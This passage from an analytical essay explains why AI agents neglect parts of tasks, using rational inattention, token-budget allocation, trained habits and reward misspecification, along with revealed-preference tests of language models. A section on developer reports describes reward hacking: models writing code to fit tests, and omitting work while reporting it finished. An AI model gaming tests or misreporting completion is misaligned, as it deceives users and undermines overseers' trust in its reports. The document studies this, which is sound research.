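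When a prediction fails, Lieder and Griffiths's method has the researcher revise the assumed mental operations and their costs, derive a new optimal strategy and test again. As with rational inattention, a test therefore means little unless the researcher fixes the costs beforehand. Lieder and Griffiths describe resource rationality as a methodological device and say it is too early to know how closely people conform to it.

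### One budget, several questions

Now suppose an agent has a shared budget of *B* tokens for several questions. Question *i* is worth *v*ᵢ, and *p*ᵢ(*b*ᵢ) is the chance of solving it with *b*ᵢ tokens. This function is the question's response curve. The agent chooses the amounts *b*ᵢ to

maximise Σ *v*ᵢ · *p*ᵢ(*b*ᵢ), with Σ *b*ᵢ ≤ *B*

If one question would gain more from an extra token than another would lose by giving one up, the agent should move a token to the first question. At the best allocation, the marginal value of a token, *v*ᵢ · *p*ᵢ′(*b*ᵢ), is therefore the same for every question that receives tokens and whose allocation can be slightly raised or lowered. This common value is the shadow price of a token, written μ here to distinguish it from the information cost λ.

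The shape of the curves determines which questions get no tokens. *Plan and Budget* (2025) assumes that each additional token is worth less than the one before, right from the start, and that a sub-question that receives *b* tokens has a shortfall of *c*/*b*^β. The first few tokens are then so valuable that every sub-question receives some.

Many response curves are S-shaped instead. A little reasoning achieves almost nothing, more makes a large difference, and then the gains level off. Wan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shadow Price of Reasoning*, found this pattern when they sampled solutions to mathematics problems from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model, and sorted them by length. Short solutions consistently failed, success rose steeply beyond a threshold, and extra length eventually added little or did harm. Sorting by length can mislead, however, because the model may ramble when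 an attempt is going badly. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* proposes a cleaner experiment that assigns budgets at random while keeping the model and question fixed.

The threshold also depends on the model. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) truncated the full outputs of six models at limits between 1K and 32K tokens. The models' average full output ranged from 4,844 tokens (Gemini 3 Flash) to 18,099 (Qwen 3.6 Plus), and the more concise models generally lost less accuracy under tight limits. The models didn't know about the limits when they wrote these outputs, so they could not shorten them to fit.

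S-shaped curves make spending all-or-nothing. Two half-finished proofs are worth less than one finished proof, so an agent that can't afford both should complete one and abandon the other. Wan and colleagues represent the benefit of spending *t* tokens as zero up to a threshold τ, and beyond it as

α(*t* − τ) · exp(−β(*t* − τ))

where α sets how steeply the benefit first rises and β how soon it fades. Measure tokens in thousands, and let τ = 2, β = 1 and α = *e*, so that the benefit peaks at 1 when *t* is 3. If tokens are free, the agent spends 3,000. As the price rises, it trims its spending slightly, to about 2,730 tokens at a price of 0.35 per thousand. Above that price no amount of reasoning pays for itself, and spending drops straight to zero. There is no price at which the agent spends 1,000 or 2,000 tokens.

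Engineers and economists face the same problem. *Maximizing a Sum of Sigmoids* (Udell and Boyd, 2014) gives the examples of bandwidth for a video call and votes in a first-past-the-post election, which are useful only in sufficient quantity. The paper proves that finding the best allocation is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. Good approximations are much easier to find when there are few constraints. With a single overall budget, a price-based approximation falls short of the best allocation by at most roughly the value of one item, however many items there are.

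### When a bigger budget means dropping a question

In the following example, the response curves are simple steps. A question scores nothing unless it receives all the tokens it needs.

| Question | Value | Tokens needed | Chance of success | Expected score | Score per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 8,000 | 0.9 | 4.5 | 0.56 |
| B | 3 | 3,000 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.80 |
| C | 3 | 4,000 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.60 |

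With 10,000 tokens, the best plan is to answer B and C, for an expected score of 4.8. A alone would score 4.5, and the agent doesn't have enough tokens to answer A together with either of the others. It leaves 3,000 tokens unused because they are too few to accomplish anything.

With 11,000 tokens, the agent can answer A and B, which together score 6.9, so it drops C, a question it would have answered on the smaller budget. At 12,000 it could answer A and C instead for the same score, but it can't answer all three until the budget reaches 15,000.

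The Gaussian model of rational inattention never produces this reversal, because in that model the first unit of attention to any aspect is the most valuable. The agent is making the best possible use of its budget when it stops answering C as the budget grows, though an observer might conclude that it was allocating its effort badly. C would also meet the definition of neglect, because with 11,000 tokens *p*(alone) is 0.8 and *p*(joint) is zero.

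The reversal depends on a hard limit. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that when tokens have a fixed price, the agent can judge each question separately by comparing its expected score with its cost. As the price falls, the agent adds B below 0.80 per thousand tokens, C below 0.60 and A below 0.56. It never drops a question, so it never chooses A and B without C at any price. If an agent trained to follow a price is then given a cap of 11,000 tokens by a user, it may answer B and C instead of the better pair, A and B, or start on all three and run out of tokens.

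Researchers can use this to check what kind of limit an agent is responding to. If a higher effort setting works by lowering the penalty on each token, an optimal agent should still answer every question it answered at the lower setting. If the setting instead raises a hard cap on tokens, an optimal agent may drop a question it answered before. The check needs repeated runs because real response curves are uncertain and success is partly luck.

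### What rational abandonment gains

Wan and colleagues built CLEAR, an allocator that divides a token budget among hundreds of mathematics problems. A small separate model reads each problem and predicts the length of its solution, which CLEAR uses as an estimate of the threshold. CLEAR then searches for the token price at which total demand matches the budget. Problems not worth solving at that price get zero tokens, which Wan and colleagues call "rational abandonment".

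CLEAR helped most when tokens were scarcest. With an average of 256 tokens per problem, splitting the budget equally solved 3.0% of a balanced mixture of problems, while CLEAR solved 14.6%. On a mostly easy mixture, the figures were 9.0% and 33.0%. With 2,048 tokens per problem, the two methods did almost equally well because most solvable problems got enough tokens either way.

Another method gave each problem tokens in proportion to its predicted need but never abandoned any. It solved 0.6% of the balanced mixture, worse than an equal split. Hard problems took most of the tokens but still didn't get enough to finish, and the easy ones got too few as well. A crude rule that dropped the harder half of the problems reached 11.0%, so most of the gain came from abandoning some problems. The exact formula for the response curve mattered little, since two other curves with a threshold did about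 as well.

Demand for tokens drops abruptly whenever a problem is abandoned, so a single price can leave part of the budget unused. This contradicts Wan and colleagues' statement that one price always matches demand exactly to the budget. In the three-question example, the unused tokens lead to a loss of up to 2.1 points. Udell and Boyd's result suggests that the loss is negligible across hundreds of problems.

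CLEAR allocates tokens from outside the model, which receives only a token limit. The experiment therefore measures how much a good allocation helps, while *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026) tests whether reasoning models can themselves allocate tokens among questions.

### Where a model's token price comes from

Users pay for tokens and models don't, so a model that uses them sparingly probably learned to do so in training. If reinforcement learning deducts a fixed amount from the reward for each token, it favours extra reasoning only when that reasoning raises the chance of success enough to offset the deduction.

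Sun and colleagues describe several variants. DeepSeek trained separate specialist versions of DeepSeek-V4 with different length penalties and context windows, then trained a single model to imitate them. Thinking Machines Lab gave its model Inkling a continuous effort value and a penalty for each token during reinforcement learning. Moonshot's penalty for Kimi K3 covers the text of tool calls as well as reasoning. It doesn't apply to tokens within a problem's budget, so it doesn't train Kimi K3 to save tokens on an easy question, though another part of its training might.

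*CODA* (2026) explicitly treats the penalty as a token price and argues for a lower penalty on harder questions, so that models reason about them for longer. This assumes that extra computation helps a harder question at least as much as an easier one. The assumption is plausible when the harder question is within reach, but on an S-shaped curve, a question far below its threshold gains nothing from a little more computation. Wan and colleagues would abandon such a question if the budget were tight.

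An agent may face several shadow prices at once. *CLAUSE* (2025) trains agents that search a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts, and sets separate shadow prices for tokens, interaction steps and the number of links explored. Raising one price encourages the agents to use less of that resource. If a coding agent had learned under a high shadow price for commands and a low one for reasoning, it might think at length about whether its function works without ever running it.

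An early attempt to train a language model directly on the value of computation came from De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*. For a question *x*, a correct answer *y* and a chain of reasoning *z*, the reward was

log π(*y* | *z*, *x*) − log π(*y* | *x*) − γ · length(*z*)

Here π is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, so the first two terms measure how much the reasoning raises that probability. γ is the penalty per token. The model generated four chains of reasoning for each question, and the researchers trained it on those whose reward was above that question's average.

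After five rounds, two small Llama models wrote 23% and 32% fewer tokens than models trained with an earlier method that rewarded only correct answers, and were slightly more accurate. The new method also widened the difference in response length between easy and hard questions, so besides reasoning less, the models had learned something about when to reason.

None of these rewards depends on what a question is worth to the user. In De Sabbata and colleagues' method, a question about grade-school science and one about a medical dose would count equally if reasoning improved the log-probability of the answer by the same amount. In the budget problem, such a model has learned μ and perhaps the response curves *p*ᵢ, but it has not been trained on the values *v*ᵢ, so it may economise sensibly and still spend too little reasoning on the most important question.

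### Does resource rationality need a price?

Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, argue that models can learn to economise on computation even when their training doesn't penalise it. They tested reasoning and ordinary versions of DeepSeek and Qwen models on 3,000 puzzles. Each puzzle contained a set of trials showing the values of 3 to 16 binary variables and an outcome. Two of the variables determined the outcome through a logical function that the model knew, such as AND, and the model had to find the pair.

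One strategy is to check each possible pair against the trials. Another is to go through the trials and eliminate every pair that doesn't fit. Elimination requires keeping track of many candidates at once, while checking pairs requires remembering only one. The models mostly checked pairs when there were few variables and shifted towards elimination as the number grew. This happened in both the reasoning models and the ordinary ones.

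XOR and its opposite, XNOR, were exceptions. With XOR, the outcome is 1 when exactly one of the two variables is 1. The DeepSeek models used elimination less for these two functions than for the others, and the Qwen models hardly used it for them at all. Hu and colleagues explain that a single trial can eliminate many pairs under AND but not under XOR, so elimination isn't worth the computation. They conclude that resource rationality emerges from reasoning at length, without any explicit reward for saving computation.

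Puzzle size predicts strategy, but only weakly. Hu and colleagues' best regression used the number of possible pairs, the number of trials and their interaction, and had a pseudo *R*² of 0.16. A score of 0 would mean predicting no better than a constant guess. The number of pairs alone gave 0.147. Most of the variation in strategy therefore had some other cause, which is hard to reconcile with a finely tuned balance of costs and benefits.

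The strategy labels are uncertain too. Another language model, Kimi K2, classified the strategy used in each answer from its reasoning. On 100 cases that people had also labelled, its labels matched theirs 86% of the time, with a kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.76. Random labelling errors would make a real trend look weaker, which may partly explain the weak regression. But if Kimi K2 tended to label long answers as elimination, its errors could also create a trend, since answers grew longer as the puzzles got bigger.

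Hu and colleagues' account of XOR came after the result, and a simple count casts doubt on it. With 16 variables, there are 120 possible pairs. In a trial where eight variables are 1 and eight are 0, an outcome of 1 under AND leaves 28 pairs, and an outcome of 0 leaves 92. If every pair is equally likely to be the right one, an average of 77 remain. Under XOR, an outcome of 1 leaves 64 pairs and an outcome of 0 leaves 56, for an average of about 60, so trials like this one eliminate more pairs on average under XOR than under AND.

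The explanation might still hold if the relevant effort is keeping track of the remaining possibilities. When the outcome under AND is 1, the model can cross out every variable that was 0 and keep a short list of the rest. Under XOR, an outcome never rules out an individual variable, so the model must keep a list of pairs, which is more work. This is plausible, but if the models had used elimination for XOR, we could have explained that equally well by the number of pairs it removes.

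The models could also have learned to switch strategies without economising. If elimination gives more correct answers on large puzzles, rewarding correct answers is enough to teach it. Hu and colleagues themselves raise another possibility, that models reason at length because they have trouble keeping track of intermediate results, not because they are deciding how much effort to spend. *MetaCtrl* (2026) notes that reasoning models tend to keep going after further work has stopped being useful. It interprets this as a failure of resource rationality and adds a controller to regulate their reasoning as it happens.

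Hu and colleagues did not measure how much computation each strategy would have needed on the same puzzle. A researcher could instruct a model to use each strategy in turn, record the tokens and errors, and use those figures to work out which strategy the model should use on each puzzle. Letting the model choose freely on new puzzles would then be a fair test, because the researcher would have made a prediction for XOR in advance.

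## Two rival explanations: trained habits and unrewarded work

In rational inattention and costly computation, neglect is a sensible way to save effort. In the trained-habits view, it comes from routine, and in the unrewarded-work view, it comes from a training reward that doesn't match the user's values.

### Effort as a routine

According to the trained-habits view, training fixes how a model approaches each type of task, including what it does first, how much it writes and when it stops. The coding agent writes the function, runs the tests and submits because coding tasks usually went that way in training. It would do the same even if the user had said that only the documentation mattered.

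Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) make this argument about the length of reasoning traces in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*. They were replying to a study that compared trace lengths with human response times. They point out that the training data for reasoning models pairs harder problems with longer demonstrations. A model that imitates such data will write more about any problem that resembles the hard ones, without estimating how much reasoning the problem needs. Its effort would appear to rise with difficulty, as it would if the model were allocating computation where it helped.

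Vankov and colleagues tested whether the extra text improves accuracy by varying the length of gpt-oss-120b's traces on six tasks, including a condition with no trace at all. Accuracy barely changed on five of the six. The model also wrote about as much when adding two-digit numbers as when adding single digits. A model that was saving tokens would have cut text that didn't improve its answers, but training would not have taught it to do this if the penalty for length was small or absent. Extra reasoning does help in some settings. *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks, found that both sizes of gpt-oss did better at high effort than at medium.

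Other experiments show that a model's verbosity depends directly on its training examples. *Learning to Reason* (2025) compared models trained on traces from gpt-oss with models trained on traces from DeepSeek-R1. Their accuracy in mathematics was comparable, but the models trained on gpt-oss traces wrote about a quarter as many tokens. In *Ministral 3* (2026), Mistral reports training a chat model on more long reasoning examples. The model improved on science and mathematics benchmarks, but it also began to reflect excessively and backtrack. In both cases, the amount of reasoning changed when the developers changed the examples, even though they did not change the value of a right answer.

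A trained habit can be subtler than writing to a standard length. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* also attributes the allocation of effort to training, but argues that token counts follow difficulty too closely to come from a simple template. It compares the models to a skilled person who solves a familiar problem in much the same way even when given more time.

Habit might also explain why models don't give up. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* found that models use more tokens on problems they get wrong than on problems they get right, whereas people spend less time on those they get wrong. A routine with no step for abandoning a problem would produce the models' pattern. So could an agent that weighs effort against reward, if it can't detect that an attempt is failing until it has used the tokens.

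### Why practice on single problems doesn't teach trade-offs

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards usually gives the model one problem at a time. If problem *i* gets *b*ᵢ tokens and the developer deducts γ per token, training pushes the model to increase

*p*ᵢ(*b*ᵢ) − γ*b*ᵢ

separately for each problem. No other problem appears in this expression. A token spent on one problem never comes out of another's share, so the model is never penalised for leaving a second question unanswered. Every correct answer also earns the same reward, which means that the model never has to leave a solvable question for a more valuable one. At most it learns a fixed token price, γ, whereas the shadow price in a shared budget rises as more questions compete for it.

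Suppose the user lists the three questions from the earlier example in the order C, A, B, with a budget of 10,000 tokens. A model that works down the list solves C with 4,000 tokens and spends the other 6,000 on A, which needs 8,000. Its expected score is 2.4, half of the 4.8 available from B and C. In training, A would have had its own budget, so persisting with it would have been right.

Most tests pose one question at a time. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* points out that this conceals whether a model can judge which problems are worth attempting. A model could therefore do well on standard benchmarks without this skill.

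The skill seems learnable. *ROI-Reasoning* (2026) trained models on several problems under one token cap, teaching them to predict how many tokens each problem would need and to skip some. Their scores improved, especially under tight budgets, and the gains carried over to budgets and numbers of problems not used in training. This supports the idea that ordinary models lack the skill because their training never required it.

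The argument is weaker for aspects of a single task. A long coding task has its own token limit, so tokens spent on documentation aren't available for debugging. An agent trained on such tasks practices making trade-offs, but only among things that affect its reward.

### A response to stated payoffs

The strict form of the trained-habits view predicts that agents will not respond to stakes. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) offers evidence against this from a game in which an agent can either answer an easy question for a reward or pay to learn which option is unsafe for its partner. In one version, Malenfant scripted the partner's behaviour and varied the query cost *k* and the agent's share α of the team's reward. An agent that cared only about its own payoff would query when α exceeded 0.35 + *k*.

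Across nine query costs, GPT-5.6 Sol switched to querying at a share that differed from this boundary by an average of only 0.013, compared with 0.024 for Nemotron-3 Ultra and 0.030 for Claude Opus 4.8. Sol never queried just below the boundary and always queried just above it.

Claude Fable 5 queried in 97.9% of the decisions where doing so lowered its own payoff, although it answered every test question about the payoffs correctly. In some explanations it put the partner's safety first, so it may have been following a priority rather than a habit. In the full game, where the partner was not scripted, its query rate fell from 55.6% when queries were free to 5.6% when they cost 0.15.

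The strict view cannot fully explain these results. But the game offered two options with numerical payoffs, so a model could work out the better one by arithmetic. An agent deciding whether to spend another thousand tokens on edge cases has no such numbers, and habit may still determine what it does.

### Rewarding part of a job

Economists studied unrewarded work long before language models existed. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses proposals to pay teachers based on their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would concentrate on the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication. Similarly, factory workers paid by the piece may produce more at lower quality, or wear out the machines.

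In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker divides attention between an activity that the employer can measure and one that it can't. The worker's effort depends only on total attention, and the worker will happily give a certain amount without any incentive. Under a fixed wage, the worker doesn't mind how that amount is divided and follows the employer's wishes. Once the employer pays anything for the measured result, an hour on the measured activity earns more for the same effort, so the worker shifts all their attention to it. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured activity, the employer does best to pay a fixed wage.

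Developers can't copy this solution, because an agent trained by reinforcement learning learns nothing from a reward that is the same for every attempt. The reward has to depend on something the agent does, and the agent will put effort into whatever is rewarded.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt the model to AI agents whose behaviour reflects a mixture of the training reward and the user's values. Let *w* be an aspect's value to the user, *r* its weight in the reward, and *s* the influence of the reward on the agent's behaviour, from 0 to 1. The agent then acts as if the aspect had the following weight:

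- measured aspect: *sr* + (1 − *s*)*w*
- unmeasured aspect: (1 − *s*)*w*

Suppose a coding agent has 10,000 tokens to divide between passing tests and handling edge cases, and its training measured only the tests. Both matter equally to the user, so *w* is 1 for each, and *r* is 1 for the tests. Let the quality of each aspect be the square root of the number of tokens spent on it, in thousands. The agent does best by its own weights when an extra token would add the same value to either aspect, which happens when it divides the tokens in proportion to the squares of those weights.

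| Influence of reward (*s*) | Tokens for tests | Tokens for edge cases | Quality on tests | Total value to user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 0.25 | 6,400 | 3,600 | 2.53 | 4.43 |
| 0.5 | 8,000 | 2,000 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 0.8 | 9,615 | 385 | 3.10 | 3.72 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

A developer who watched only the test score would see steady improvement as the reward's influence grew, while the value to the user fell by 29%. Most of this loss comes after *s* = 0.25, where the value has fallen by only about 1%.

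Here the agent spends no tokens on edge cases only when *s* is 1, because the square root makes the first few tokens so valuable. If quality were instead ln(1 + tokens in thousands), the agent would abandon edge cases once *s* reached about 0.91. As with Gabaix's cost functions, whether the agent neglects a task completely depends on how much the first bit of effort achieves.

Wang and Huang prove that whenever the reward has some influence and omits some aspect of the work, an unmeasured aspect never gets more effort than is best for the user, and generally gets less. The proof assumes that effort has diminishing returns and that effort on one aspect doesn't improve another. It establishes the direction of the distortion but not its size. They also state, incorrectly, that a measured aspect gets too little effort whenever its reward weight is below its value to the user. With *r* = 0.9 and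 *s* = 0.5 in the example, tests receive about 7,800 tokens, more than the ideal 5,000, because edge cases have lost even more weight.

They expect the problem to worsen as agents gain tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. Ten tools form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, so the developer's checks soon fall behind. One could test this by giving the same model more tools and grading the aspects of its work that training never measured.

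Rewarding one aspect can also help another. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) explains that economists call tasks substitutes when effort on one makes the other harder, and complements when it makes the other easier. Holmstrom and Milgrom found a stronger case for rewarding measured work when the tasks are complements. An agent that reads code closely to pass the tests may find edge cases more easily, but writing the documentation still takes separate effort.

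### Reports from AI developers and researchers

AI researchers usually discuss this problem as reward hacking, a common name for specification gaming, especially during training. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) found that reinforcement learning makes such behaviour more common. They also cite Anthropic's explanation of why Claude Sonnet 3.7 sometimes wrote code to fit particular tests. Anthropic attributed this at least partly to training that had rewarded it. This behaviour is a shortcut rather than neglect, but training could teach neglect in the same way if the reward is not reduced for missing work.

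*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, applies the argument to neglected work. It draws mostly on experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On large, loosely specified tasks, Opus 4.5 often left parts out and then reported that it had finished. It tended to skip parts that were harder, more likely to go wrong and difficult to check with a program. The essay suggests that training on hard-to-check tasks rewarded models for leaving out parts where they might visibly fail, and for not mentioning the omission. This would happen if graders noticed failed attempts more readily than omissions.

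In one example, a user asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can switch between jobs while waiting. The model added asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they tested hadn't changed.

When the user asked whether it had completed all the instructions, the model typically admitted at once that it hadn't. It had probably already noticed the missing work, though it may have found out only when the question prompted it to check.

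The essay reports one user's experience on unusually demanding tasks, and its explanation is a guess about training, which outsiders can't inspect. It also mentions that a length penalty, or the risk of reaching the token limit, could have rewarded stopping early. The model would then have learned to treat each extra token as a drawback, as in the costly-computation account.

### Separating the explanations

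The unrewarded-work view is mathematically the same as rational inattention with the training reward in place of the user's values. In the Gaussian model, Wang and Huang's mixed weight replaces *w* in the threshold 2*w*σ² ≤ λ.

In the earlier coding example, with λ = 1, the agent acquired 2 bits of information about tests, 1.5 about edge cases and 0.5 about documentation. Suppose its training measured only the tests, at their true value, and *s* is 0.6. The weight on documentation falls from 1 to 0.4, which is below the threshold, so the agent ignores it. Information about edge cases drops to about 0.84 bits, and information about tests stays at 2. But an agent that fully shared the user's values would also ignore documentation if λ were 2. A maintainer who sees only that the documentation is poor can't tell whether the cause is the agent's training or a higher λ.

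The two explanations make different predictions when the stated stakes differ from the trained rewards. Suppose the user says that documentation now has a weight of 10. With λ = 1, an agent that shares the user's values acquires about 2.2 bits about it. At *s* = 0.6 the agent acquires 1.5 bits, and at *s* = 1 it still acquires none. A weak response to stated stakes would therefore suggest that the reward has displaced the user's values. However, if training also rewarded the model for following stated priorities, the reward would change with the stakes and the predictions would converge again.

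Where an agent cuts corners also depends on what it has learned to seek. Redwood Research suspects that models pursue the appearance of success. If so, telling an agent that someone will review its documentation should improve the documentation, even if its value to the user hasn't changed. A rationally inattentive agent with the user's values would respond only if it took the review as a sign that documentation mattered more than it had thought.

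Trained habits and unrewarded work are harder to tell apart, because a behaviour that training rewards can become a habit. Changing the order of the instructions would help. If the agent skips documentation because the request comes last, it should write the documentation and skip something else when the request moves to the top. If training never rewarded documentation, the agent should skip it wherever the request appears.

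The table shows what each explanation, in its pure form, predicts when one factor changes and the rest stay the same. For costly computation, the prediction about difficulty follows from S-shaped response curves. *Predictive Scheduling for Efficient Inference-Time Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) calculated how best to divide tokens among problems of known difficulty and found a matching pattern. Small budgets went mostly to easy problems, and larger ones extended to medium and then hard problems.

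| Change | Rational inattention | Costly computation | Trained habits | Unrewarded work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user raises the stakes of one aspect | More attention to it, once its value passes the threshold | More computation on it, if thinking further could improve the result | No response | No response if training never rewarded that aspect |
| One aspect becomes harder | Less attention if information about it costs more; more if the agent becomes less certain | More computation while success is within reach, then none | The usual effort for tasks that look similar, even if success is out of reach | More effort only if it raises the measured score; hard, unmeasured parts go first |
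| The instructions list the aspects in a different order | No change | No change | Neglect moves to whatever now comes last | No change |
| Training measures one of two aspects that matter equally to the user | No difference between them | No difference between them | No difference if both were equally common in training | More effort on the measured aspect |
| The budget grows | The agent takes up neglected aspects in order of value and uncertainty, and drops none | The agent attempts harder or more valuable questions, and may drop one under a hard cap | Little change, unless the old limit cut the routine short | Extra effort goes to measured aspects, and unmeasured ones stay neglected |

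## Testing whether a language model is rationally inattentive

Economists can test whether a person is rationally inattentive without knowing the person's information costs. They need to know the payoffs and record the true state and the chosen action over many trials. Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean proved in 2015 that such data fit the theory for some information cost if and only if they satisfy two conditions, "no improving action switches" (NIAS) and "no improving attention cycles" (NIAC). *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (Caplin, Martin and colleagues, 2025) explains both conditions and adds a stricter one for agents with a fixed capacity.

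Two teams of engineers have applied these conditions to language models, and both concluded that the models behave consistently with the theory, but their experiments were weak tests of it.

### Acting well on the available information

NIAS stands for No Improving Action Switches. Suppose a coding agent decides, for each of many functions, whether to add a special branch for empty strings. If adding the branch to every function where the agent left it out would have raised the total payoff, the agent made poor use of whatever it knew, and it fails NIAS.

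Let *P*ᵢ(*a*, *x*) be the share of trials in decision problem *i* in which the state was *x* and the agent took action *a*, and let *u*ᵢ(*a*, *x*) be the payoff. For every action *a* that the agent takes and every alternative *b*, NIAS requires

Σ_x *P*ᵢ(*a*, *x*) · *u*ᵢ(*a*, *x*) ≥ Σ_x *P*ᵢ(*a*, *x*) · *u*ᵢ(*b*, *x*)

With two states and the same reward for either correct answer, this means each action must be right at least half the times the agent takes it. Even an agent that never reads the code and always leaves the branch out will pass if most functions don't need one.

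### Attending where it pays

NIAC, or No Improving Attention Cycles, compares problems with different payoffs. Suppose an agent is right 80% of the time when a correct answer is worth 1, and 70% of the time when it is worth 3. Its expected payoffs add up to 0.8 × 1 + 0.7 × 3 = 2.9. If it swapped its attention between the two problems, the total would be 0.7 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.1. The agent fails NIAC because the swap would raise its total expected payoff without adding any work.

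No information cost could justify the agent's choices. Let *K* be the extra cost of being right 80% of the time instead of 70%. The agent chose the extra accuracy at a stake of 1, where it was worth 0.1, which is rational only if *K* is at most 0.1. It turned down the same accuracy at a stake of 3, where it was worth 0.3, which is rational only if *K* is at least 0.3.

The general condition treats each action as a signal of what the agent learned. Let *G*ᵢ(*P*) be the highest payoff in problem *i* for someone who has only the information that the actions in *P* reveal:

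*G*ᵢ(*P*) = Σ_a max_b Σ_x *P*(*a*, *x*) · *u*ᵢ(*b*, *x*)

For any sequence of problems from 1 to *n*, NIAC then requires

*G*₁(*P*₁) + *G*₂(*P*₂) + … + *G*ₙ(*P*ₙ) ≥ *G*₁(*P*₂) + *G*₂(*P*₃) + … + *G*ₙ(*P*₁)

An agent that is right 75% of the time at both stakes passes, because a swap changes nothing. But it contradicts the standard model with a constant λ. At λ = 1, the choice rule gives an accuracy of 73% at a stake of 1 and 95% at a stake of 3, and no value of λ gives 75% at both. The agent's behaviour fits a cost that is zero up to 75% accuracy and prohibitive beyond it, which amounts to a fixed capacity.

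### A stricter test for a fixed capacity

If an agent's capacity is fixed, it could have used the attention it paid in one problem in any of the others. Its own attention should therefore serve it at least as well in each problem as attention borrowed from elsewhere. Caplin and colleagues call this condition No Improving (Action or Attention) Switches, or NIS. For every pair of problems *i* and *j*, including *i* = *j*, it requires

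Σ_a Σ_x *P*ᵢ(*a*, *x*) · *u*ᵢ(*a*, *x*) ≥ *G*ᵢ(*P*ⱼ)

They prove that a dataset fits a fixed capacity exactly when it passes NIS, and that any dataset that passes NIS also passes NIAS and NIAC. If only the reward for a correct answer changes between problems, NIS requires accuracy to stay the same.

| Accuracy at stake 1 | Accuracy at stake 3 | NIAC | NIS (fixed capacity) | Fits a constant λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
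| 80% | 70% | Fail | Fail | No |
| 75% | 75% | Pass | Pass | No |
| 70% | 80% | Pass | Fail | No |
| 73% | 95% | Pass | Fail | Yes, λ = 1 |

People usually resemble the third row. In an experiment in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention* (Dean and Neligh, 2023), 52 participants judged whether 49 or 51 of the 100 balls on a screen were red. A correct answer earned a 5%, 40%, 70% or 95% chance of winning $40. Caplin and colleagues' reanalysis puts accuracy at about 67%, 71%, 72% and 75% respectively. This pattern passes NIAC, but it fails NIS because participants could have earned more at the lowest stake by paying as much attention as they did at higher ones.

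The rise in accuracy is also far smaller than the standard model predicts. With a constant λ, the log-odds of a correct answer are proportional to the stake. Here the stake rose nineteenfold and the log-odds rose by a factor of about 1.6. A λ that fits accuracy at the lowest stake would predict almost perfect accuracy at the highest. Averaging over people with different information costs might explain part of the discrepancy. But Dean and Neligh also concluded that an entropy-based cost doesn't fit, although people do adjust their attention to incentives. A language model could therefore deviate from the constant-λ prediction and still be as rationally inattentive as people are.

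Caplin and colleagues found that a fixed capacity fits how people judge the size of an angle, because higher rewards hardly improved their accuracy. When people counted dots, giving the worst-paid quarter of trials the same attention as the best-paid quarter would have raised earnings in the worst-paid quarter by almost 24% of the maximum. Caplin and colleagues suggest that extra effort helps with counting but not with seeing an angle. The same could happen with a language model. If more tokens don't improve its work on some aspect of a task, a rationally inattentive model wouldn't use more of them there when the stakes rise.

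Small samples can produce false failures. In a third experiment, people decided which of two shapes was more common on a screen. They were right 69% of the time for a reward of 16 points and 68% for 32 points. These results violate NIAC if taken literally, but a difference of one percentage point could easily be chance.

Tests of a fixed capacity must also treat the whole task as one decision problem. Suppose an agent can reach 90% accuracy on edge cases and 60% on documentation, or the reverse, and that one aspect is worth 3 points and the other 1. If the agent favours the more valuable aspect, it expects 3.3 points rather than 2.7, so it passes NIS. A researcher who looked only at edge cases would see accuracy rise from 60% to 90% as the stakes rose, and would wrongly conclude that the agent's capacity was not fixed.

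Caplin and colleagues also report that an image classifier trained to find pneumonia in chest X-rays passed NIAS and NIAC but failed NIS. They treat the loss function, the score that training minimises, as the source of such a classifier's incentives. The result therefore concerns how training responds to incentives, and a finished language model might respond differently to payoffs in its prompt.

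### Recovering a utility from a model's answers

*Interacting Large Language Model Agents* (Jain and Krishnamurthy, 2025) applied NIAS and NIAC to two classification tasks. In one, an agent built on a Llama model sorted social media comments into six levels of hate speech. In the other, ChatGPT-4o-mini read Amazon reviews and answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the reviewer would recommend the product.

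For the reviews, the state was whether the product was good or bad, which Jain and Krishnamurthy judged from its average rating. The actions were the eight possible combinations of answers to three questions. NIAC needs at least two decision problems to compare, so they treated the reviews at each star rating, from one to five, as a separate problem.

The prompt mentioned no payoffs, so the researchers had to infer them. Their method searches for utilities and information costs that satisfy all the NIAS and NIAC inequalities. Trivial utilities can satisfy them too, so the method picks the solution that satisfies them by the widest margin. Utilities may differ between star ratings, so by the paper's formula the review task has 85 unknowns: 16 utilities for each of the five ratings, plus five information costs.

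The method found solutions, and Jain and Krishnamurthy concluded that the models are rationally inattentive. In the hate speech task, the recovered utility was generally higher for correct classifications, and highest for recognising the most toxic comments. In the review task, the utilities for good and bad products were nearly equal for one-star reviews and grew further apart as the rating rose.

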